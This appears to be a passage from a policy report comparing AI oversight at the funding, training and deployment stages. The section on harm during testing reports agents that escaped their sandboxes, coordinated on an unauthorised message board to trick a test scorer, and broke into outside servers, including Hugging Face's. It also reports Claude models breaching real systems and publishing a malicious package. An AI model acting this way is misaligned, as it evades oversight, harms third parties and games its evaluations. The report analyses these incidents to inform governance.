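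Compute is a poor measure of a biological model's danger, which depends more on the training data. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data because of the risk of misuse. A reviewer would learn more from asking which viruses are in the data than from adding up the compute hours.

A large request is therefore better evidence of risk than a small request is of safety. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that regulators use a compute threshold only to decide which models need further scrutiny, and update it over time. Using a threshold this way works if missing some risky projects is acceptable or the funder has another way to find them.

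### Measured capability

SB 53 requires California's technology department, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test based on compute does quite well on all three.

Capability is hard to use as a measure when a grant is awarded, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. If a bad test result brings extra regulation, developers also have a reason not to run the test. A funder can partly address this last problem by specifying the tests in the award and withholding the remaining compute hours until it has the results.

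Many projects also begin with an existing model, and testers may already have published results for it. The ministry could ask applicants which model they will start from, or which model's outputs they will train on. Their answers would draw attention to the student's distillation project, which a compute threshold would miss. Heim and Anderljung suggested something similar for models hosted on NAIRR. Researchers would have easy access to most of them but would apply separately to use those with a high potential for misuse.

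### Field of use

The applicant's field is known at the start, and anyone can understand it. If effects depend mainly on context, as Frazier and Reddie argue, the field should also predict harm better than compute does. Heim and Anderljung's extra rules for health care would cover a clinical project that used only a few hundred hours of compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules based on use can apply too widely. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, insurance and other services. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

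This is less of a problem for a funder that only uses the field to choose which applications to read twice. If 60 of 500 applicants tick "health care" and an expert spends an hour on each, the second reading takes 60 hours. But a team that wants to make language models better at reasoning might honestly tick no sensitive field, and its model could still be used in a hospital. The size of the compute request is a useful second check in such cases.

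### The developer's total spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Such a developer might have to regularly disclose any major new abilities it has found in its models and how it looked for them. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as new. The rules could also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

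A company might try to avoid the test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent more than $100 million on compute. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easier to look up but is a weaker sign of AI activity. A start-up could spend $2 billion of its investors' money on training and still earn less than $500 million, while a university that runs hospitals could exceed that threshold from patients' bills alone.

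A spending test would do little to sort compute grants. The example grant is worth about $30 million, or 3% of the proposed $1 billion limit, and most universities would never come close to it. If a company over the limit joined the consortium, the ministry could at least ask for the company's existing safety disclosures. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate those developers. Nearly every recipient of public compute is well behind the frontier.

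## In which cases does the choice between funding and deployment break down?

Most frontier developers train their models on compute that governments didn't pay for, and in 2026 some of those models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Neither a review of public grants nor a review at deployment would have covered those tests. Several other arrangements leave similar gaps, and in some cases paying for compute and deploying AI are the same act, so a government can't choose which to review.

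### Harm during training or testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out through a shared service for installing software. They then found login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and exploited previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of its servers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

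In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on an inquiry for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The inquiry covered only 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards.

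The trouble had started in a training run, where agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May and one reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity within days, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the software service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. Agents had a new board running by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

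Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened during pre-release tests, in environments built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error in the environments gave them access.

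In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. In a later assessment, it withdrew some of its claims about what the models had believed, and concluded that the models had also shown a bias towards continuing in their reasoning and had acted recklessly. Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months.

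A review at deployment would have come too late for all of these incidents, and it would never have covered the OpenAI research model. Pre-release testing has a similar limit. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Senator Mark Warner proposed making companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Government testers would also need secure environments. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

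No ministry paid for the OpenAI tests, but public programmes do fund AI security research, and a committee that funded a similar project could learn a lot from the application. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, to confirm that each task has a solution, and to stop any run that goes out of bounds. The second check matters because 93% of the tasks discussed on the July message board were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A funder could include all three checks in its application form.

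A funding review could not have found the unknown flaws in the software service. Security questions in compute programmes also tend to cover who can access the system, not whether agents can escape it, as they did here. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A committee has much less time for each application.

Ordinary law still applies to harm caused during a test. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a non-profit group has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law and wants a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. The lawsuit does not depend on who paid for the compute or whether the model was for sale, but it could only begin after the break-in.

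### AI that a developer uses itself

Developers can also use a model extensively without releasing it. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

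Anthropic's own speed-up figures vary widely. The technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7 times, which did not account for the newest unreleased models. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

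The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The company has no plans to release one of them, Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) adds that Model 2 is more capable than Mythos 5. Hospitals cannot buy Model 2, so their assessments will never cover it.

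If Model 2 had needed public compute, the funder would have known the size of the training run, the security plan and perhaps the company's intention not to release the model, which might have looked reassuring. But the funder would probably not have known how much the model would speed up work on its successors. If progress becomes twice as fast, an assessment that would have stayed current for a year is out of date in six months.

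Development and deployment can also overlap. When Anthropic's researchers use one model to help build the next, they are deploying the first and developing the second. Someone who wants assessment to wait until deployment should therefore accept a review of internal use, since the model is already doing real work. But most deployment rules apply to public bodies or to companies making decisions about customers. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. It requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not cover smaller harms.

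Outsiders can review internal use if the developer gives them access. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes researchers with much the same access to internal systems as staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though it has accepted free use of companies' models.

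However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers must therefore largely trust METR's judgement. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. It also had the right to veto an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but redacted nothing from it.

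### Compute granted for inference

If the ministry gives machine time to a hospital that already has the clinical model and wants to run it, the applicant is also the deployer. The hospital can say which wards will use the model and how far doctors will rely on its summaries, so the main objection to early review, that nobody can know these things yet, mostly no longer applies. The ministry could ask for the hospital's own impact assessment before releasing the machine time.

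The amount of compute would be a very poor guide to the need for review. In the earlier example, each hospital summarised 50,000 notes a year. Assume that each summary takes 20,000 tokens, including the patient's earlier records, that the model has 100 billion active parameters, and that the chips reach only 10% of their peak speed:

- 50,000 summaries × 20,000 tokens = 1 billion tokens
- 1 billion tokens × 2 operations × 100 billion parameters = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP
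- 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP ÷ 3.56 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per accelerator-hour = about 560 hours

At the on-demand price used earlier, a year of summaries would cost about $2,200, slightly more than the value of a doctoral student's 500-hour award. All 200 hospitals together would need only about 1.3% of the hours in the consortium's training grant. A ministry that reviewed only large awards would miss all of these hospitals, even though a wrong summary could injure their patients.

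The company that runs the computers might help the ministry identify such awards. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers can probably tell large-scale training from inference using billing records and basic technical data. Providers can also measure how much compute a customer has used. But those records would not show whether a doctor reads the full notes before prescribing.

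Inference isn't always deployment. OpenAI's agents were running trained models when they broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI was testing those models. In reinforcement learning, a model also produces answers throughout its training. A funder that sorted awards into "training" and "inference" would still have to ask what the applicant was doing. When an applicant does want computing time for a live service, one review can cover both funding and deployment, except that the ministry and the hospital could both miss errors that show up only across many hospitals.

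### Open-weight release

A ministry may well want the consortium to publish its model, since taxpayers paid for it. If the funding terms required publication, nobody would be in charge of deployment as a whole. One hospital might run an exact copy while a software company adapts another for insurance claims and someone abroad uses a third to answer patients' questions. The hospital can assess its own copy, but it has no reason to look for the others and no power over them.

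The ministry would know about the plan to publish the model before anyone trained it. It could ask about dangerous material in the training data and insist on tests before release, but it could not foresee who would download the model or how they would change it.

An assessment of a hosted model may not apply to one whose weights are published. Anthropic tested the classifiers supplied with its released Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked all three of the company's main incidents. These classifiers are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any such checks. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

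A released model is also harder to correct. If the consortium discovers that its model leaves out allergies, it can fix a hosted version once. If hospitals run their own copies, it has to warn each of them, and it may not know which hospitals they are. Assessments of compute funding and deployment would both miss the release, which removes the developer's control but is neither an award of compute nor a use of the model.

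### Privately financed compute

A condition on public compute affects nobody who buys their own chips, and private spending is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. That is about $83 million an hour. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend the amounts in several public programmes, treating euros and Canadian dollars as US dollars:

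| Public programme | Amount | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| The example grant | About $30 million | 22 minutes |
| NSF's regional hubs | $100 million | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Canada's sovereign computing system | Up to $890 million over seven years | 11 hours |
| The 2023 plan for NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years | 31 hours |
| The EU's planned fund for AI "gigafactories" | €20 billion | 10 days |

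The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and public researchers rent some of the machines. But even if only a tenth of that total went to AI, the four companies would match Canada's seven-year budget in less than five days.

A deployment review can cover a privately funded model once a public body or a regulated company uses it, and the state compute thresholds also apply to private developers. Unless another law applies, nobody has to review a privately funded model below those thresholds before release, and many private uses will not be reviewed afterwards either.

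Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers fill part of this gap. A provider could verify who its largest customers are, keep records of their use, check whether they had reported a training run, and cut off those who broke the rules. Banks already do similar work to prevent money laundering. But without access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently check what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular test.

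Many of the largest developers own their data centres or work closely with the companies that do. A provider would then be checking itself or an important partner. Heim and colleagues say the rules should also cover this internal use, and warn that developers might move to countries with weaker oversight. Their proposal would give regulators much better information about who is training large models, but someone else would still have to assess the effects on patients or benefit claimants.

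### Grants that free a recipient's own machines

Money and machine time are interchangeable, so a grant for one project can pay for another. Suppose a university owns 1,000 accelerators and uses 600 for a weather model and 400 for a clinical model. The ministry has doubts about the clinical project but happily awards the university 500 accelerators for weather research. What the award pays for depends on what the university does next:

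| | Weather model | Clinical model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the award | 600 of its own | 400 of its own |
| After, if weather research stays the same size | 500 public and 100 of its own | 900 of its own |
| After, if weather research grows to 800 | 500 public and 300 of its own | 700 of its own |

If weather research stays the same size, the whole award has in effect gone to the clinical model, which now has more than twice as many accelerators as before. If weather research grows to 800 accelerators, the clinical model still gains 300, or 60% of the award. The ministry's records are the same in both cases, and they are accurate, because the public machines ran only weather simulations.

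A reviewer of the weather project would find nothing wrong with it. A hospital that later bought the clinical model could still assess its use, but would have no reason to know that the weather grant had helped pay for the model. If the university kept the model for its own research, perhaps nobody would review it.

The ministry could ask applicants how they use their own machines and what they would do with any machines the award freed up. NIH went further when it applied its guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment at an institution that took its money. A similar rule for compute would close much of the gap at universities, but it would be a heavy condition for a small award, since a physicist who needed 500 hours of computing time might have to report what every other department was doing. The ministry could reasonably ask only those applicants who have large machines of their own.

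### Loans, land, shares and advance purchases

A government can support compute without awarding a grant. The US Energy Department has offered land for AI data centres at four of its sites. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying largely with grants it had already promised the company. A few months later the British government said it would spend up to £100 million as a first customer for new AI chips from British companies, if the chips met an agreed standard.

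In an advance purchase, the funder is also the customer. Suppose a health ministry pays the consortium $30 million now to train the clinical model, in return for five years' use in its own hospitals. The payment has the same effect on training as a grant. But US federal AI policy covers purchases and not grants, so if a federal agency made the deal, whether anyone reviewed the project before training could depend on which of the two it was called.

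Early review could be unusually good when a health ministry agrees to buy a model in advance, because the ministry can still refuse to pay and its hospitals can explain how they expect to use the model's summaries. But the hospitals may be reluctant to find fault with something the ministry has already agreed to buy. The ministry and the hospitals could also overlook later buyers, such as an insurer that wants to use the same model to judge claims.

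A loan gives the ministry a financial interest in the model's success. A grant is gone once spent, whether or not hospitals use the model. If the ministry lends the consortium $30 million, it may be repaid only if the model sells, so it could lose the money by rejecting the model. When the ministry's own hospitals are the customers, the consortium repays the loan with money from their budgets. An official in charge of the loan might still care more about the repayment than about those budgets.

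Shares create a similar conflict, since a government that owns part of a developer gains when more people use the developer's models. Leasing land is a little different, because the government can set terms that last as long as the lease. It could require yearly reports on electricity use long after construction, but it may never learn what its tenants train. For all these forms of support, someone without a stake in the sale should do the review.

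### A state that funds, builds and uses AI

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and AI models. The department is to train scientific models and build agents that can test hypotheses and automate parts of research, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and new materials. It had 270 days from the order to show an initial version of the system working on at least one problem.

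The Energy Department pays for much of the compute, builds the system and uses it in its own laboratories. A planner could still examine the programme before the money was spent, and a laboratory could assess a particular use later. But the department isn't making an award to an outside applicant or buying from an outside supplier, so if a reviewer objects, it has to halt its own work.

The breeder reactor programme raised the same difficulty, but in that case an outside group could sue under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Act would not require the department to study social effects such as lost jobs or misuse of a model.

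The federal rule on deployment, M-25-21, does not help much either, because many of the Genesis Mission laboratories' projects fall under its exemptions for research and national security systems. A federal hospital would need an AI impact assessment for a tool that ranks patients, but a laboratory might not need one for an agent that designs a new material.

The 2026 biology policy would cover dangerous laboratory experiments that an agent proposed. Nobody has a similar duty to ask what happens when a company partner adapts a Genesis model for a purpose outside science. In this case, funding and deployment belong to a single programme, and the exemptions leave much of it uncovered.

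### Energy and water

A data centre uses electricity whether its models help patients or write advertisements. At the 1.4 kilowatts each assumed earlier, the consortium's 4,000 accelerators would use about 12,100 megawatt-hours over 90 days, roughly as much as 1,100 American homes use in a year. If the site evaporated one litre of water per kilowatt-hour, it would also lose about 12 million litres. A weather model that ran on the same chips for the same time would use as much electricity and water.

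A hospital would see very little of this. By the earlier calculation, a year of summaries for all 200 hospitals takes about 112,000 accelerator-hours, or 157 megawatt-hours at the same power use. The training run used about 77 times as much before any hospital signed a contract. Popular general-purpose models may use more energy in deployment than in training, because millions of people use them every day.

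The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a bill that Senator Ed Markey and four colleagues introduced in June 2026, avoids the choice between funding and deployment. It would require anyone operating an AI data centre with a capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts to report yearly, regardless of who paid for the site or whether it is used for training or inference. The reports would cover energy, water, pollution, noise, light and electronic waste, and the EPA would publish them except for confidential business information.

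The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) cites Energy Department figures showing that data centres' energy demand tripled in the last decade and could double or triple again by 2028. By then, the largest data centres could use 16 to 33 billion gallons of water a year. The bill would have the EPA study AI's environmental effects within a year and forecast how they will change over the next two, five and ten years.

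A separate building for the consortium's 4,000 accelerators would be far below the bill's limit, which corresponds to about 36,000 accelerators at 1.4 kilowatts each. If the consortium used cloud credits instead, its job might run in a data centre that had to report. But the operator's report would cover the whole site, so the public might not learn how much the publicly funded project had used. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could include environmental data in the wider records they keep.

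A yearly report also comes after construction, and the bill would not require an operator to consider other locations before building. A public funder could ask about other locations before the plans were final, but it has no such power over a privately funded site. In the US, federal aid that covers less than half the cost of a data centre may not trigger an environmental review.

Some environmental effects depend on how the models are used. The bill requires EPA to consider whether AI makes energy systems more efficient or speeds up polluting activities such as extracting fossil fuels. A planning authority can measure a data centre's electricity and water use, but those measurements don't show whether an oil company is using the models to find oil.

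### Where the gaps are

Inference grants and advance purchases pose the smallest problem for separate reviews of funding and deployment, because one reviewer can examine the award and the use together. The problem is more serious when neither the funder nor the user is required to conduct a review.

| Case | What a funder could see | What a deployer could see | What both could miss | What the case shows |
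|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or testing | Test plans and sandbox design, if the compute is public | Nothing yet | New ways out of the sandbox | Gap |
| Internal use | The size and security of a public training run | How staff use the model, if the developer assesses it | Its effect on later models | Both |
| Inference grant | The planned service | The same service in use | Errors spread over many users | Not distinct |
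| Open weights | The plan to publish | Its own copy | Other people's changes and uses | Gap |
| Private compute | Nothing | Uses that the law covers | Unregulated development and use | Gap |
| Freed machines | The harmless project | The other project, if someone deploys it | The link between the two | Gap |
| Loan, land, shares or advance purchase | The terms, and sometimes the planned use | Actual use | Other buyers; its own conflict of interest | Often not distinct |
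| State programme | The whole plan | Uses in its own offices | Research that the rules exempt | Both |
| Energy and water | The demands of a public site | A small share of the total | Private sites and their combined demand | Gap |

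## How could review be divided between funding, training and deployment?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows enough to justify controlling it. This dilemma divides supporters of early and late review. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, points out that Collingridge also looked for ways to govern technology despite the dilemma. One way is to divide a review into stages and ask at each stage only questions that someone can answer by then.

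### One assessment for the whole programme

Under US environmental law, an agency can assess a whole programme and then rely on that analysis when it assesses related projects. The U.S. Code's *Title 42* lets it do so for five years without reviewing the analysis again, unless substantial new circumstances or information change how serious the harm appears. After five years, the agency must check that the analysis and its assumptions still hold. It can rely only on a document that opponents could challenge in court.

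*Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, a set of answers from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), explains how agencies divided the work. The later documents covered conditions at a particular site or phase and left out issues that the agency had already analysed or decided. CEQ rescinded the regulations behind those answers in a final rule in January 2026, but the five-year rule remains in force because Congress wrote it into the statute.

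A compute ministry could divide its work in the same way. The programme assessment would settle what the awards share, such as the machine's electricity use, the datasets several projects need and the terms every recipient must accept. The consortium's own assessment could then leave out electricity use and concentrate on its clinical notes.

Five years would be too long for the assessment's findings about models, though. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls 243-fold in five years. A model that takes 7 million H100 hours today would then take about 29,000, so a finding that small awards are harmless could be wrong well before the assessment expired. Estimates of a building's electricity use would stay accurate for longer, so the ministry could give them a later expiry date.

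Some questions may also go unanswered at both levels. The programme's assessors may leave the question of harm to patients to the project's assessors, who then assume that the programme assessment dealt with it. To prevent this, the ministry could list who must answer each question, and when.

### Money released in stages

Three UK research councils took another approach with SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project they funded in 2010. Its scientists were studying whether a balloon could hold up a 20-kilometre pipe that would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere and cool the planet. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but they also wanted to test a one-kilometre pipe outdoors, using water. Parkhill and Pidgeon report that the main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), followed its peer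 reviewers' advice and held back the money for the test. To get it, the team had to pass a "stage gate" by satisfying an independent panel that it had:

- identified the risks of the test and reduced them to an acceptable level
- complied with the relevant regulations
- explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly
- described possible future uses and effects, and arranged to keep reviewing them
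- found ways to learn what the public and other interested groups thought

In June 2011 the panel accepted the team's answers on risk and regulation but wanted more work on the other three points. The team still announced the test in September. More than 50 organisations signed a petition against it, and EPSRC postponed the test. The partners cancelled it in May 2012.

The test itself was very unlikely to cause harm. In *Testbed news* (2012), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, project leader Matthew Watson described it as pumping 150 litres of pure water, or two baths, over a deserted field. He still thought it was premature because no international agreement governed this kind of research. Some of his colleagues disagreed, arguing that aircraft could already carry sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere, so the test would not enable anything new. People who think a compute grant makes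 little difference make a similar argument.

Watson's other reasons were more practical. Peter Davidson had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the scientists proposed the project, and most of the team learned the details only a year into it. Davidson insisted that he had told EPSRC, according to Scientific American's *Canceled*. None of the panel's five criteria directly covered who stood to profit. Watson also wrote that any further delay would amount to cancellation, because the team needed the results for its computer models while the project was still running.

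It is unclear how much the stage gate contributed to the trial's cancellation. REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study for the UK's national assessment of university research, claims that the researchers' framework resulted in the withdrawal. Universities submit these studies to show that their research had effects, so they have a reason to claim credit. However, Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that the team's statement linked the decision to the lack of EPSRC approval. The gate probably contributed by delaying the test, but the patent dispute might have ended it anyway.

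Participants in the study that Pidgeon (2013) describes distinguished between approving research and approving its use. Almost all would have let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. Likewise, a panel that lets the consortium train its model has not decided that hospitals should rely on the model.

Phil Macnaghten and Richard Owen, whose framework the case study credits, reviewed the process in *Nature*. They wrote that the criteria should have existed before the project began, and that nobody should have announced a date until the team had met them (quoted in The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2011). For a compute funder, this means publishing the criteria with the call for applications.

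ARIA, a newer UK research agency, has built this kind of gate into its climate-cooling programme from the start. According to *Programme oversight and governance*, ARIA first funds preparation and public engagement, and a team needs separate approval before it gets money for an outdoor test. Before that decision, ARIA publishes an independent environmental impact assessment and lets local people respond. An oversight committee then makes a recommendation, but ARIA's *Response to Oversight Committee* (2025) confirms that the chief executive decides whether to release the money. ARIA publishes both the recommendation and the decision, so outsiders can see when its leadership overrules the committee.

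### Duties that follow a model

In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life, including after release. According to the European Commission's guidelines, that life starts with the first large training run. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing.

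In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies these rules to covered models that it has deployed externally and to some internal deployments, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or connecting the model to new tools increases the risk.

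These events suit AI better than a fixed five-year term, because a model can change several times in a year. But the duties apply only if a developer puts its model on the EU market and the model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. If the consortium's model falls below the compute threshold, the duties may not apply, even though the model could still omit a patient's allergy.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' voluntary safety policies also typically include plans to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after it. Under these policies, the developer generally decides for itself whether the results are good enough to continue.

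### Who wants the gate where

The 2026 proposals differ on where to put the main checkpoint and on whether a reviewer can stop anything there. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) would put it in the funding agreement. They want funders to require independent evaluation from design through deployment, in proportion to a system's power over people, and to pay for it from the deployment budget. The paper covers systems used in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, such as tools for hospitals and welfare offices. They count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments there in ten years, compared with 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

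They also want the funder to secure the right to publish before anyone knows the results. Eticas, Galdon Clavell's organisation, audited a system that gave 3.9 million children a risk score for a national child-welfare service. The auditors concluded that in practice the system detected poverty. They delivered their report in March 2020, and the institution that commissioned it never released it.

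Their best precedent comes from medicine. In 2005 medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials, and registrations tripled within two years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, in which the share reporting positive results fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may explain part of that drop. Still, the example shows that someone who controls a late stage, such as publication, can enforce a duty at a much earlier one. The paper discloses that Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, so the proposal would also benefit Eticas financially.

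OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed frameworks that put the main checkpoint just before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses the one OpenAI proposed for the US in June. Under this framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

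Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose, so both have an interest in what those rules say. OpenAI's version would replace state laws with federal ones and let the company release a model even after a bad evaluation. Anthropic's version would give the government a veto over Anthropic too, but an established developer can probably cope with a long approval process more easily than a start-up. Khan also points out that OpenAI's definition of safety covers only catastrophic risks. It would exclude a missed allergy or an unfair benefit decision.

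In September, OpenAI repeated that it wanted mandatory national rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). That month it also called for safety cases before frontier training continues, which would move review back into development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Before training, that setting is the developer's own computers, so the developer would have to show that the model can't escape from them or sabotage the work.

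In August, OpenAI chose to pause its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A rule requiring safety cases would add much less to such voluntary pauses if the developer judged its own safety case. A company that has paused its own training also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to face the same rule.

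### The example grant in stages

The ministry can combine these approaches for the consortium. It assesses the programme once, releases the accelerator-hours in instalments, and attaches duties to the model that continue after day 90. At the rounded price of $30 million, the instalments could be:

| Instalment | Time on 4,000 accelerators | Accelerator-hours | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
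| Trial run | 9 days | 864,000 | $3 million |
| First part of the main run | 45 days | 4.32 million | $15 million |
| Rest of the main run | 31.5 days | 3.024 million | $10.5 million |
| Final tests and repairs | 4.5 days | 432,000 | $1.5 million |

The full review would then work as follows:

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Reviewer | Power to stop | What reopens the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
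| Programme | What do all the projects share? | Site plans, budget, common datasets | Ministry staff, after public comment | Change or drop the programme | A year passes, or a new kind of misuse appears |
| Award | May the consortium use these notes, and can it protect the model? | Permissions, security plan, test plan | A doctor, a data lawyer and a security engineer | Refuse the application or add conditions | New data or a new partner |
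| Day 9 | Did the trial use only permitted notes, and do the planned tests work? | Data records and a small trial model | The lawyer and the engineer | Withhold 90% of the hours | A change to the dataset |
| Day 54 | Has the model gained abilities that the plan did not mention? | Tests on a version saved on day 40 | Outside testers | Withhold 40% of the hours | A dangerous result on any later day |
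| Before release | How often does the model omit an allergy, and who could misuse a published copy? | Tests on notes kept out of training | Independent doctors and testers | Withhold the last 5% and forbid publication under the award | More training, or a different form of release |
| Hospital use | How far do doctors rely on the summaries? | A local trial | A hospital reviewer with no part in the purchase | Refuse the purchase or switch the model off | A new use, an update or a serious error |
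| All hospitals | Do small errors add up? | Pooled error reports | The health regulator | Suspend use or order a warning, if the law allows | A rise in similar errors |

Few projects need all seven stages. A team simulating ocean currents, for example, might need only the programme assessment and a one-page declaration. Staff can use the size of the request and the field of research to help decide which projects need all seven. The discussion at the award stage can resemble Stanford's.

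The day-54 review uses a version of the model saved on day 40, so the testers have two weeks to work while training continues. If the machines sat idle until a decision was made, each day would waste 96,000 accelerator-hours, worth about $333,000. A decision ten days late would cost $3.3 million, unless the operator had shorter jobs ready to run in the meantime.

The last instalment gives the ministry little leverage, because by then the consortium has a trained model and may not care much about another $1.5 million of machine time. The original award therefore has to ban publication before the tests, with repayment or exclusion from later awards as the penalty.

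### Duplicated work

The design saves work only if later reviewers can use earlier answers. Suppose each hospital's assessment takes 40 hours, 15 of them on questions that every hospital has to ask, and that answering those questions once for everyone takes 100 hours. With 200 hospitals, the total falls from 8,000 hours to 100 + (200 × 25), or 5,100. The shared work saves time overall once seven hospitals buy the model, but if only two do, the ministry will have spent 100 hours to save 30.

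The hospitals also have to trust the answers, because the total rises to 8,100 hours if they repeat every check. They are more likely to trust a file with the test results, the reviewers' names and any objections than one with only a certificate.

### Approvals that become automatic

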